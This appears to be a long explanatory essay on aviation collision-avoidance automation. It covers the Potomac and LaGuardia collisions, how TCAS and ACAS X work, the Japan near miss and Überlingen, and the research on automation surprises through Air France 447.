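No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS does not issue one to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground, and the airliner was at about 450 feet. Wagner (2026), who led the investigation's work on the airplane's systems, described this limit in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* as a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts, and found that TCAS had worked as designed.

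The pilots did not discuss the advisory. They were turning to land on a short runway in the dark, and they could hear the controller approving visual separation, which may have reassured them. Investigators later had two airline crews fly the approach in a simulator and search for traffic for five seconds when the advisory sounded. One captain saw only the river. The other found that he was too high when he began to search, so he broke off the landing.

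The NTSB also examined what newer equipment would have done. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their position about once a second, and those with ADS-B In can receive these broadcasts and traffic data from ground stations. The FAA requires ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace but does not require ADS-B In anywhere. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting because someone had set up its transponder wrongly. The board found that this did not contribute to the accident, since radar was tracking the helicopter and the airliner had no ADS-B In. ACAS Xa is a newer system meant to replace TCAS on airliners.

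| Seconds before impact | Warning | Recipient | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | ADS-B In: traffic ahead, low, three miles | Airliner's crew | Simulated |
| 48 | Tablet app: traffic ahead, two miles, 500 feet above | Helicopter's crew | Simulated |
| 35 | ADS-B In: traffic ahead, low, two miles | Airliner's crew | Simulated |
| About 27 | ACAS Xa traffic advisory | Airliner's crew | Simulated |
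| 26 | Conflict alert | Controller | Real |
| 19 | TCAS traffic advisory | Airliner's crew | Real |

The helicopter crew had access to tablets that could run the app in the table. But their helmets could not play its sound, and pilots in their unit did not usually look at tablets while flying low over Washington.

A resolution advisory would have been more useful than an earlier traffic advisory, because airlines train their crews to obey it at once. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each type of equipment, varying the errors in the position data. It counted near midair collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Compared with TCAS as it works today, the risk fell by more than 65% when TCAS could issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet, and by more than 90% with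 ACAS Xa and the same 300-foot limit.

Most of the 90% reduction came from lowering the height limit rather than from using newer equipment. ACAS Xa currently has the same height limits as TCAS, so it would not have issued a resolution advisory either. ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, cut the risk by more than 50% without any change to the airliner, but it is still in development.

The simulations can show whether equipment would have given an order on these flight paths, and whether the order would have come in time. They assumed that pilots obeyed within five seconds, which a busy crew might not do. They also covered only variations of a single encounter, so they can't show how often a lower limit would make airliners abandon safe landings elsewhere. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the 900-foot limit is a mistake. The board asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits and require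 them only if they prove safe.

The ADS-B In result is weaker evidence that the accident was avoidable. An alert 59 seconds ahead would have given the crew time to look for the helicopter, but it was hard to pick out from the city lights until about 10 seconds before impact. The pilots would probably have had to question the controller or break off the approach because of a symbol on a screen. No certified ADS-B In product was available for that type of airplane at the time, so the airline could not simply have bought one.

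### Why alerts go unheeded

Designers of the tower's conflict alert face the same trade-off between missed threats and nuisance alerts. Staff at Reagan National told investigators that they heard the alert often, sometimes for aircraft already moving away from each other. The alert activated five times in the 18 minutes before the collision.

Some invented numbers show why even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 encounters between aircraft is a real threat. The software detects 99% of real threats and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless encounters. In 10,000 encounters it will almost certainly detect the one real threat, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. The chance that a given alert is true is

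$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1 in 100. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends mainly on how rare real threats are. Raising detection to 100% would hardly change it. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, making about 1 alert in 11 true. But the simplest way to do that is to wait for stronger evidence before sounding the alert, which leaves less time to act.

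An alert with a 1% chance of being true is still worth checking if ignoring it could lead to a collision. But each check takes attention away from other aircraft, and a controller who has checked a hundred false alerts will probably treat the next one as routine.

Real conflict alerts are useful more often than the invented ones, at least by a looser standard. In research cited by the NTSB, Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities in 2007. They estimated that 81% to 87% were nuisance alerts, so between about 1 in 5 and 1 in 8 was useful. Even a useful alert very rarely means that a collision is about to happen. Around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of alerts, and the researchers found no operational errors in those cases. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert sounded.

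The Washington controller responded fairly quickly, but he had no sign that this alert was worse than the earlier ones. The software uses three methods to look for conflicts, and all three trigger the same sound and flashing letters. The board recommended that alerts reflect the severity of the conflict, and an FAA manager testified that different colours or sounds were possible.

Suppose the software in the invented example could sort its roughly 100 alerts and put five, including the real one, in a top category. An alert in that category would then have a 1 in 5 chance of being true, which is high enough to justify ordering a turn at once. The software would not have to detect anything new. But it might put a real threat in the bottom category, where controllers would give it even less attention than they do now.

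### The recommendations

The final report contains 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The NTSB wants ADS-B In, with audible alerts for pilots, wherever ADS-B Out is already required. It also wants ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing ones that must carry TCAS, and ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace. Other recommendations concern people and procedures, such as limits on how long supervisors can work without a break and a warning when one radio transmission blocks another. The board did not propose letting software on the ground give orders to aircraft.

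The FAA's most direct response, which needed no new software, was to remove the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts in March 2025 and to stop using runway 33 during certain helicopter flights.

Congress has concentrated on equipment. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and restrict the military's exemptions from broadcasting. The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In years before the collision, and it listed the FAA's failure to adopt such recommendations among the contributing factors.

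### The runway at LaGuardia

Late on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet from Montreal was landing at LaGuardia when it hit a fire engine crossing the runway. According to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), both pilots died and 39 other people went to hospital, with six serious injuries reported.

As in Washington, one controller was covering two positions. AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* attributes this to another ongoing emergency. The controller cleared the fire engine to cross as the jet descended through 100 feet, according to AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026), and then called several times for the fire engine to stop.

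One of the two firefighters on board heard an early call to stop but did not know who it was for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he understood when the controller said "Truck 1", but by then they were already on the runway. A spoken instruction had again failed to reach the right people in time. Both vehicles apparently tried to swerve. The jet was travelling at about 104 miles an hour and the fire engine at 29, according to Good Morning America.

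Two automatic systems monitored the runway. The first, ASDE-X, tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and alerts the tower if it predicts a collision. The fire engine had no transponder, so ASDE-X could not reliably determine its position and predicted no conflict, according to AP's *Firefighter heard ‘stop, stop’ before LaGuardia jet crash*.

The second system is a set of red runway entrance lights that signal crossing traffic to stop. Software switches the lights on and off without waiting for the controller. They were red when the fire engine started to move and went out about three seconds before the collision. Reuters (2026) reports that the system normally turns them off two or three seconds before an airplane reaches each intersection, so on the preliminary evidence they worked as designed.

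The firefighters therefore had the controller's permission to cross, but software was signaling them to stop. It is still unclear why they went ahead, why their vehicle had no transponder, or why the controller cleared them with a jet so close. In its April 2026 update, the NTSB described its information as preliminary and gave no probable cause.

### Would software with authority to act have helped?

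In Washington, software on the ground might have prevented the collision by ordering the airliner to climb when the conflict alert began, 26 seconds before impact. If the pilots had responded in five seconds, as in the simulations, they would have been at about 460 feet. Just levelling off there would have taken them roughly 180 feet over the helicopter. A safety alert from the controller six seconds later would have left less room, but probably enough. The content of his message therefore mattered more than the delay.

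The same authority would have applied to every other conflict alert that evening, including any for aircraft that were already diverging. Each unnecessary order could send an airliner away from its runway and into airspace where other aircraft were taking off or crossing. In the invented example, the software would order about 100 unnecessary manoeuvres for every collision it prevented. If 1 in 100 of those manoeuvres caused a collision, the benefit would disappear. The real risk that an abandoned landing causes a collision is probably far lower, so automatic orders might still save lives overall. But they would cause delays, and crews who received many unnecessary orders might start to hesitate before obeying.

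Software could instead take over separation minutes earlier, when there is time for a gentler solution. It would then need a minimum distance to enforce, which visual separation doesn't have. If the FAA had let the software hand responsibility to any pilot who reported traffic in sight, it could have approved the same request that the controller did. With a fixed minimum of, say, half a mile, it would have delayed one of the two aircraft long before they collided. Controllers could apply that rule too, with the same flight delays. Software might apply it more consistently on a busy evening, but if it relied on the helicopter's barometric altitude, it could also misjudge the helicopter's height by about 100 feet.

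At LaGuardia, ASDE-X did not predict a collision, so letting it act on its predictions would have made no difference. Software issuing clearances from the same incomplete data could have produced a worse result, since the controller at least recognised the danger and told the fire engine to stop.

A more promising design would check each crossing clearance against the airplanes about to land. The software would need to know the jet's position and that someone had just received permission to cross, but not the fire engine's position. The controller gave that permission by voice, however, so the software would have to recognise speech or, like URET, rely on the controller to type in each clearance.

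The entrance lights could already signal without a controller's approval, but they could not stop a vehicle. Automatic brakes linked to the lights could have stopped the fire engine. However, they could also stop one in the middle of a runway because of a faulty signal, or keep one from reaching a burning airplane. Fire crews would therefore need an emergency override, and they might already have been using it that night because another emergency was under way.

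## Airborne collision avoidance: software that overrules the controller

TCAS issued no resolution advisory over the Potomac because the airliner was too low. Higher up, it can instruct a crew to climb or descend, and the crew is supposed to obey even if a controller has just told them the opposite. That rule wasn't clear when the equipment entered service. In both a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a collision over Germany in 2002, one crew followed the software while the other followed the controller.

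### How TCAS II works

TCAS II, the version that airliners carry, works without ground equipment. According to a 2011 FAA booklet, the system sends out a radio signal about once a second. The signal triggers the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer air traffic control radar. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply usually includes the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

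In busy airspace, replies from older transponders can overlap and become unreadable. TCAS therefore uses a method called whisper-shout. It first sends a faint signal that only some of these transponders pick up, then a series of stronger ones, each paired with a pulse that keeps most of those that just answered from replying again.

From successive replies, TCAS estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, known as tau:

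$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}.$$

Two airliners approaching head-on at 35,000 feet, each flying at 450 knots, close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. At that altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when tau, the estimated time to closest approach, falls to 48 seconds, and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. The pilots get the first warning when the aircraft are 12 nautical miles apart and the order to manoeuvre at 8.75 nautical miles. If the aircraft were closing at only 300 knots, the order would come at about 2.9 nautical miles. Near the ground, the thresholds shrink to as little as 20 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 for a resolution advisory, because longer ones would produce too many unnecessary alerts.

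Tau fails when two aircraft converge slowly. At a closing speed of 36 knots, two aircraft 1.5 miles apart have a tau of 150 seconds, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a fixed distance, 1.1 miles for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude. It also applies a vertical test, so an aircraft passing far above or below does not trigger an order.

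To choose a direction, TCAS then models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. In the head-on example, that leaves about 30 seconds of manoeuvring, which moves the aircraft roughly 700 feet. TCAS aims for at least 600 feet of vertical separation at this altitude. It generally picks the direction that gives more separation, but it avoids sending an aircraft through the other's altitude if it can achieve enough separation without doing so. It also picks the mildest order that will work, which may be only to stop climbing.

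If both crews climbed, they could still collide, so the first TCAS unit to choose a direction sends the other a message that restricts it to the opposite one. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address, which is unique to each aircraft, reverses its choice. Until the danger has passed, the units repeat these messages every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse their orders to the crews.

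TCAS II automates everything except the avoidance manoeuvre, which is still up to the pilots. They normally disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

### From hidden displays to a legal requirement

Work on airborne collision avoidance began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. By the early 1970s, manufacturers had equipment that worked in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines rejected it because it would have given too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports, and crews would have stopped trusting it. It also protected an aircraft only against others that carried it.

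TCAS, which the FAA decided to develop in 1981, avoided the second problem by using transponders that most aircraft already had. Piedmont Airlines tested a prototype on about 900 hours of scheduled flights in 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots so that observers could study the advisories without anyone acting on them. Piedmont's pilots could not see the displays and manoeuvre in response until a second trial in 1987. By then an airliner and a private aircraft had collided over Cerritos, California, and Congress responded by making TCAS II compulsory. The final deadline for airliners with more than 30 seats was the end of 1993.

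The FAA's early studies suggested that resolving an advisory would take less than 300 feet of vertical movement in 90% of cases. In routine service, pilots often moved much further, which disrupted controllers' plans, so engineers revised the software and the training. ICAO made the equipment compulsory worldwide for larger airliners from 2003.

### The near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines 747 was climbing out of Tokyo towards Okinawa while a DC-10 of the same airline approached from South Korea. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller had cleared the 747 to 39,000 feet, and the DC-10 was level at 37,000 feet on a crossing course. He noticed the conflict about eight minutes after the clearance. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, but told the 747 instead.

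TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed. The 747's pilot kept descending, as the controller had instructed, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). Both aircraft were now descending towards the same point. The 747's crew manoeuvred violently at the last moment and avoided a collision, but 100 people on board were hurt.

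Japan's investigators estimated that the aircraft passed 105 to 165 metres apart horizontally and 20 to 60 metres vertically. Fullbrook (2002) gives a distance of only 10 metres, but also reports that the investigators wanted international rules to give TCAS orders precedence over those of controllers. Their final report came out on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision that such a rule might have prevented.

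### Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed near the town of Überlingen. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes a control room with few of its usual safeguards. One controller was working while his colleague rested in a lounge, a night-time habit that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the computer system, so the radar was running in a fallback mode that did not show conflict alerts on the screen. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off. The controllers told investigators they did not know about the written instructions for this work, which did not list its effects on each workstation.

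The controller then had to use a second workstation and a different radio frequency to guide a delayed Airbus to a nearby airport.

Controllers at a German centre in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could in theory have warned the crews on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. Zurich's own audible alert still worked and sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

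| Seconds before impact | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic advisory | TCAS traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend to 35,000 feet | Level at 36,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | Starting to descend |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS orders a faster descent |
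| 13 | Descending | Crew reports the TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | Descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

One of the five people in the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but pushed the nose down again when the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The controller also said that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

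Either set of orders alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, but it was dangerous mainly because the Boeing's crew was following TCAS.

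### Which order comes first

The Tupolev's crew had reasons to think the controller's instructions took priority over TCAS. Their flight manual described watching for other aircraft and correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicted with a clearance. The Boeing's operator told its crews never to manoeuvre against an advisory.

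ICAO's documents did not settle the matter. One said that pilots must avoid moving in the opposite direction to an advisory, but another said that the equipment was an aid to pilots and left them full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict. Russia's rules of the air would have called for the Tupolev to descend because the other aircraft was on its left, though the investigation does not establish that the crew had this in mind.

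Differences in the crews' training made the contradiction harder to resolve. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS in the classroom and aboard a parked aircraft, and the operator said its pilots had never encountered a real TCAS event.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the management of Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company. Skyguide received the most criticism in the final report, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

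ICAO tightened its procedures in 2003. If a resolution advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, pilots must follow the advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns that pilots are responding to an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. The controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre until the pilots have returned to their clearance or acknowledged a new one.

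A rule that put the controller first would have been just as clear, but it would not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The controller instructed only the Tupolev's crew, who would have descended as told, while the Boeing's crew, with no instruction to the contrary, would still have followed TCAS down. For a controller-first rule to work, the controller would have to know what TCAS had ordered or instruct both crews in time. In 2002 the equipment could send its advisories to the ground, but that function was not in use. The two TCAS units, by contrast, had already coordinated compatible orders.

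American guidance in the 2011 booklet allows another exception for crews who can definitely see the aircraft that caused the advisory and can stay clear of it. This makes sense on a clear day near parallel runways, where advisories are often unnecessary. But a crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft, which is the same weakness that visual separation has.

### An order that can reverse

Engineers also changed the software to cope with a crew that disobeys it. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen, 7.0, could already reverse an advisory if the situation changed. But *TCAS II version 7.1* describes cases in which version 7.0 failed to do so when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as the two at Überlingen did while descending.

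Version 7.1, which regulators now require in European airspace, checks for such a "vertical chase". In a case like Überlingen, it could have ordered the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was clearly not climbing. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the same logic applies when the other aircraft has no TCAS and its movements defeat the first advisory.

A reversal can be dangerous if the disobedient crew starts to comply just as the other crew's order reverses. Both aircraft will then move in the same direction again until the disobedient crew reacts to its own new order. The software allows only one such reversal per encounter between two TCAS aircraft. This limit prevents a series of contradictory orders, but it also means that TCAS cannot reverse its orders again if the crews' maneuvers conflict a second time.

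The new version also changed some wording. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots sped up. The message is now "Level off, level off", which requires level flight even when a smaller change would be enough. The new order is much harder to misunderstand, but pilots will sometimes depart further from their clearance than necessary.

### ACAS X: calculating the rules

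Engineers wrote TCAS II's rules, adding special conditions as problems emerged. A change that fixes one kind of encounter can have unexpected effects on another. In the late 2000s, researchers at Lincoln Laboratory started developing ACAS X, a replacement for which engineers specify what they want to avoid and a computer calculates when to issue each advisory.

The calculation starts from a simplified description of an encounter, called a state. It includes the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the seconds left before they meet horizontally, and the advisory the pilot has already received. The calculation assigns the largest penalty to a near midair collision and smaller ones to issuing any alert, strengthening an order, or reversing one. It uses probabilities to describe what might happen in the next second, since pilots may respond late and the other aircraft may climb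 faster or level off.

The computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft meet, a method called dynamic programming. With $k$ seconds left, the expected cost of choosing advisory $a$ in state $s$ is

$$J_k(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} J_{k-1}(s',a').$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate penalty for the advisory, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$ a second later. The last term assumes that the system will make the best choice from then on. "No advisory" is one of the options. Engineers put all the results in a large table before the equipment is installed.

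A small example with invented numbers shows why the later decision has to come first. An aircraft is descending towards an airliner in level flight. There is a 99% chance that it will level off 1,000 feet above, as its controller instructed, and a 1% chance that it will continue. Let a collision cost 1 and an alert 0.001, so that a collision is as bad as 1,000 alerts. An immediate alert costs 0.001 and removes the danger. The alternative is to wait five seconds and alert only if the aircraft hasn't levelled off, with a 2% chance that the late manoeuvre fails. The expected cost of waiting is

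$$0.01 \times (0.001 + 0.02) = 0.00021,$$

about a fifth of the cost of an immediate alert, so the system should wait. But if the late manoeuvre would fail 20% of the time, waiting would cost 0.00201, and the system should alert at once. TCAS II has a hand-written rule for this situation, which delays the order to the level aircraft by up to five seconds. With ACAS X, the delay follows from the costs and probabilities.

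In flight, the equipment's measurements contain errors, so it cannot determine the exact state. Instead, it looks up each advisory's cost in several plausible states, weights those costs by how likely each state is, and chooses the advisory with the lowest average. It does not learn during the flight, so the same measurements, advisory history and settings always produce the same advisory.

The method still requires people to judge how many nuisance alerts are worth accepting to prevent one collision. A higher penalty for alerts makes the system wait longer before issuing one, which means fewer interruptions but less room for error. Developers ran simulated encounters and adjusted the penalties based on the results, so some of the old hand-tuning remains in a different form.

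### Gains and proofs

RTCA, the standards body behind "free flight", published a standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2018. In the developers' simulations, ACAS Xa produced fewer near collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS II. Improving both is stronger evidence than improving one, since moving the alert threshold might be enough to improve one. The Washington simulations also favoured ACAS Xa, once both systems could issue orders at lower heights. All these gains come from models of traffic and pilots, because collisions between airliners are too rare to compare accident rates.

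Simulations can also miss rare combinations of events. In 2015, Lee and colleagues used a search program that steered simulated encounters towards near collisions to find the most likely ways ACAS X could fail. This method finds weaknesses faster than random testing, but it can't show that none remain.

Jeannin and colleagues, also in 2015, described the motion of the aircraft with equations and proved under which conditions a given advisory would keep the aircraft apart, provided that the pilot responded as assumed. They then compared these conditions with the ACAS X table and found places where its advice conflicted with the proof. Such a conflict isn't always a fault, because a stronger order a few seconds later may still prevent the collision, but engineers can use it to identify which entries to examine.

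A version for drones used a table of about two gigabytes, so researchers tried replacing it with small neural networks that approximate it. Engineers can look up any entry in a table, but a network is harder to check because it can give a wrong answer between two tested inputs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues developed a method for proving statements about such networks. They proved several of the properties they tested and found that the networks violated others. The networks were research prototypes, and airliners do not carry them.

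Even a complete proof would depend on its assumptions about pilots, and there the evidence is less reassuring.

### Do pilots follow the orders?

In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings to report how pilots near Boston responded to TCAS orders to climb. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved the opposite way.

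According to FAA slides for a 2024 ICAO meeting, an advisory does not necessarily mean that the aircraft nearly collided or even lost separation, so these figures do not show that a quarter of advisories nearly ended in disaster. Some of the pilots near Boston had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they could ignore the order. The recordings are also about two decades old and come from one area.

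The FAA found in 2011 that better software and training had greatly reduced the problem, and that reports of pilots going the wrong way had become rare. Its booklet gives no percentages, and voluntary reports probably miss some cases that radar would catch. Pilots had been especially reluctant to follow orders that reversed the aircraft's direction, such as an order to climb during a descent, and did not follow most of them. Engineers responded by changing the software to tell both aircraft to level off first when there was time. Twenty-one years after the near miss in Japan, a European safety bulletin, the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022), still gave following the advisory as its most important lesson.

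Airbus automated the remaining step by letting the autopilot fly the advisory. Regulators first certified the function on the A380 in 2009, and Airbus later offered it on other models. If the autopilot is on, it performs the manoeuvre while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect it at any time. This changes the arrangement from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. If the autopilot is off, the cockpit display shows the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

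An autopilot would probably carry out TCAS orders more promptly and accurately than a pilot. At a vertical speed of 25 feet a second, a pilot who takes ten seconds to react instead of five loses about 125 feet of vertical distance. An autopilot should also be less likely to overshoot, which can injure passengers or bring the aircraft close to a third one. Automatic execution helps most when crews respond slowly or clumsily, and less when they have decided to do something else. It might not have saved the Tupolev, whose pilot switched off the autopilot's pitch control to obey the controller in the same second that TCAS ordered a climb.

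### The estimated benefit, and why software got the authority

According to safety studies cited by the FAA, TCAS reduces the number of near midair collisions by more than 90%. That figure accounts for the near collisions that TCAS itself causes, for instance by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

The estimate depends on accurate altitude reports, on the other aircraft not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory, and on pilots responding as the software's design assumes. Suppose that 100 near collisions would occur without TCAS, and that it would prevent 90 of them if every crew complied. If crews ignored a quarter of the advisories and nothing else intervened, about 32 near collisions would remain, 25 of them because of ignored advisories. The reduction would then be about two-thirds instead of 90%. This calculation is pessimistic because the other aircraft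 often has TCAS too and can avoid the collision by itself, but it shows that pilots' behaviour can matter more than further refinements to the software.

The short time available is probably the main reason authority could pass to software here. With 35 seconds left, a controller would have to notice the conflict, choose a manoeuvre, find a gap on the radio, and get an answer from the right crew. Zurich's fallback radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, whereas TCAS updates about once a second.

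TCAS also has a narrow task: it orders only vertical manoeuvres and need not consider schedules, fuel or the best route to the airport. Most unnecessary advisories cause little more than an altitude change of a few hundred feet and some disruption for the controller. But TCAS has incomplete information about terrain and weather, so warnings about the ground and dangerous wind shifts take priority over its advisories. Pilots can also refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft.

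Controllers keep aircraft apart whether or not TCAS is working, so the rules in force in 2002 let an airliner fly for up to ten days with the equipment broken. Software that took over this job from controllers would need its own backup.

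## Automation surprises: what happens to people who supervise machines

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people worse at watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits, because pilots have supervised automation for longer than controllers have. It includes three crashes that killed 574 people, but also a fatal accident rate that has fallen with each new, more automated generation of airliners.

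### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from a machine requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. After years of only watching, an experienced operator who could once bring a process smoothly to a new level may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner would. Taking over also requires an understanding of how the process behaves, which people develop by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automation of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never get that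 practice.

The person taking over also needs to know what the process is doing now. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to an alarm does not have that time, and usually needs more skill than normal because something has gone wrong.

Supervisors also find it hard to keep watching a display when little happens. In experiments by Norman Mackworth, volunteers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. This is a serious decline for a safety job, but Bainbridge overstated it when she cited the experiments as evidence that nobody can keep their visual attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail.

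If a company installed the software because it decides better or faster than people, the people supervising it cannot verify each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge still saw a role for automation. She thought shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and inexpensive. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

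### Pilots and cockpit modes

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. In airliners, modes are the usual cause. The flight management system can fly a descent in several modes, which control speed and height differently, and can switch between them when the aircraft reaches a target or gets too fast or slow.

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots whom the automation had surprised or confused were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages may be too high for pilots in general.

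In one report, a crew had levelled off lower than planned but had not entered the new cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the aircraft should have started down, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the system made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

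Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft and six were finishing their training for it. Most handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, would push the levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back, unless the pilot disconnected it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals.

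The pilots only described what they would do in the abandoned take-off. In a real one, some might have felt the levers move and held them back, as two of them suggested. The pattern still fits Bainbridge's argument, because the gaps were in situations that rarely occur in routine airline flying.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the crew doesn't fully understand how it works, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's movements instead of the displays, which left less time to recover. In a simulator experiment described in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007), an experimenter triggered the wrong descent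 mode during an approach, and 10 of 12 pilots did not detect the steep descent until the aircraft was well off its path.

Misunderstanding what the automation is doing can cause a crash. In July 2013, the pilot of an Asiana Airlines 777 approaching San Francisco believed that the autothrottle would maintain his speed, but his earlier actions had put it in a mode that left the engines at idle. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died.

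### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report on the accident in 2012.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

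At that moment, the aircraft was still flying normally. The crew could have kept the nose and the engine power roughly where they were until the speed readings recovered, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he could not work out what was happening either. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

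The stall warning became misleading. The software silenced it when speed readings fell below 60 knots, because it treated those readings as invalid. Deep in the stall, the warning therefore stopped while the nose was high, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

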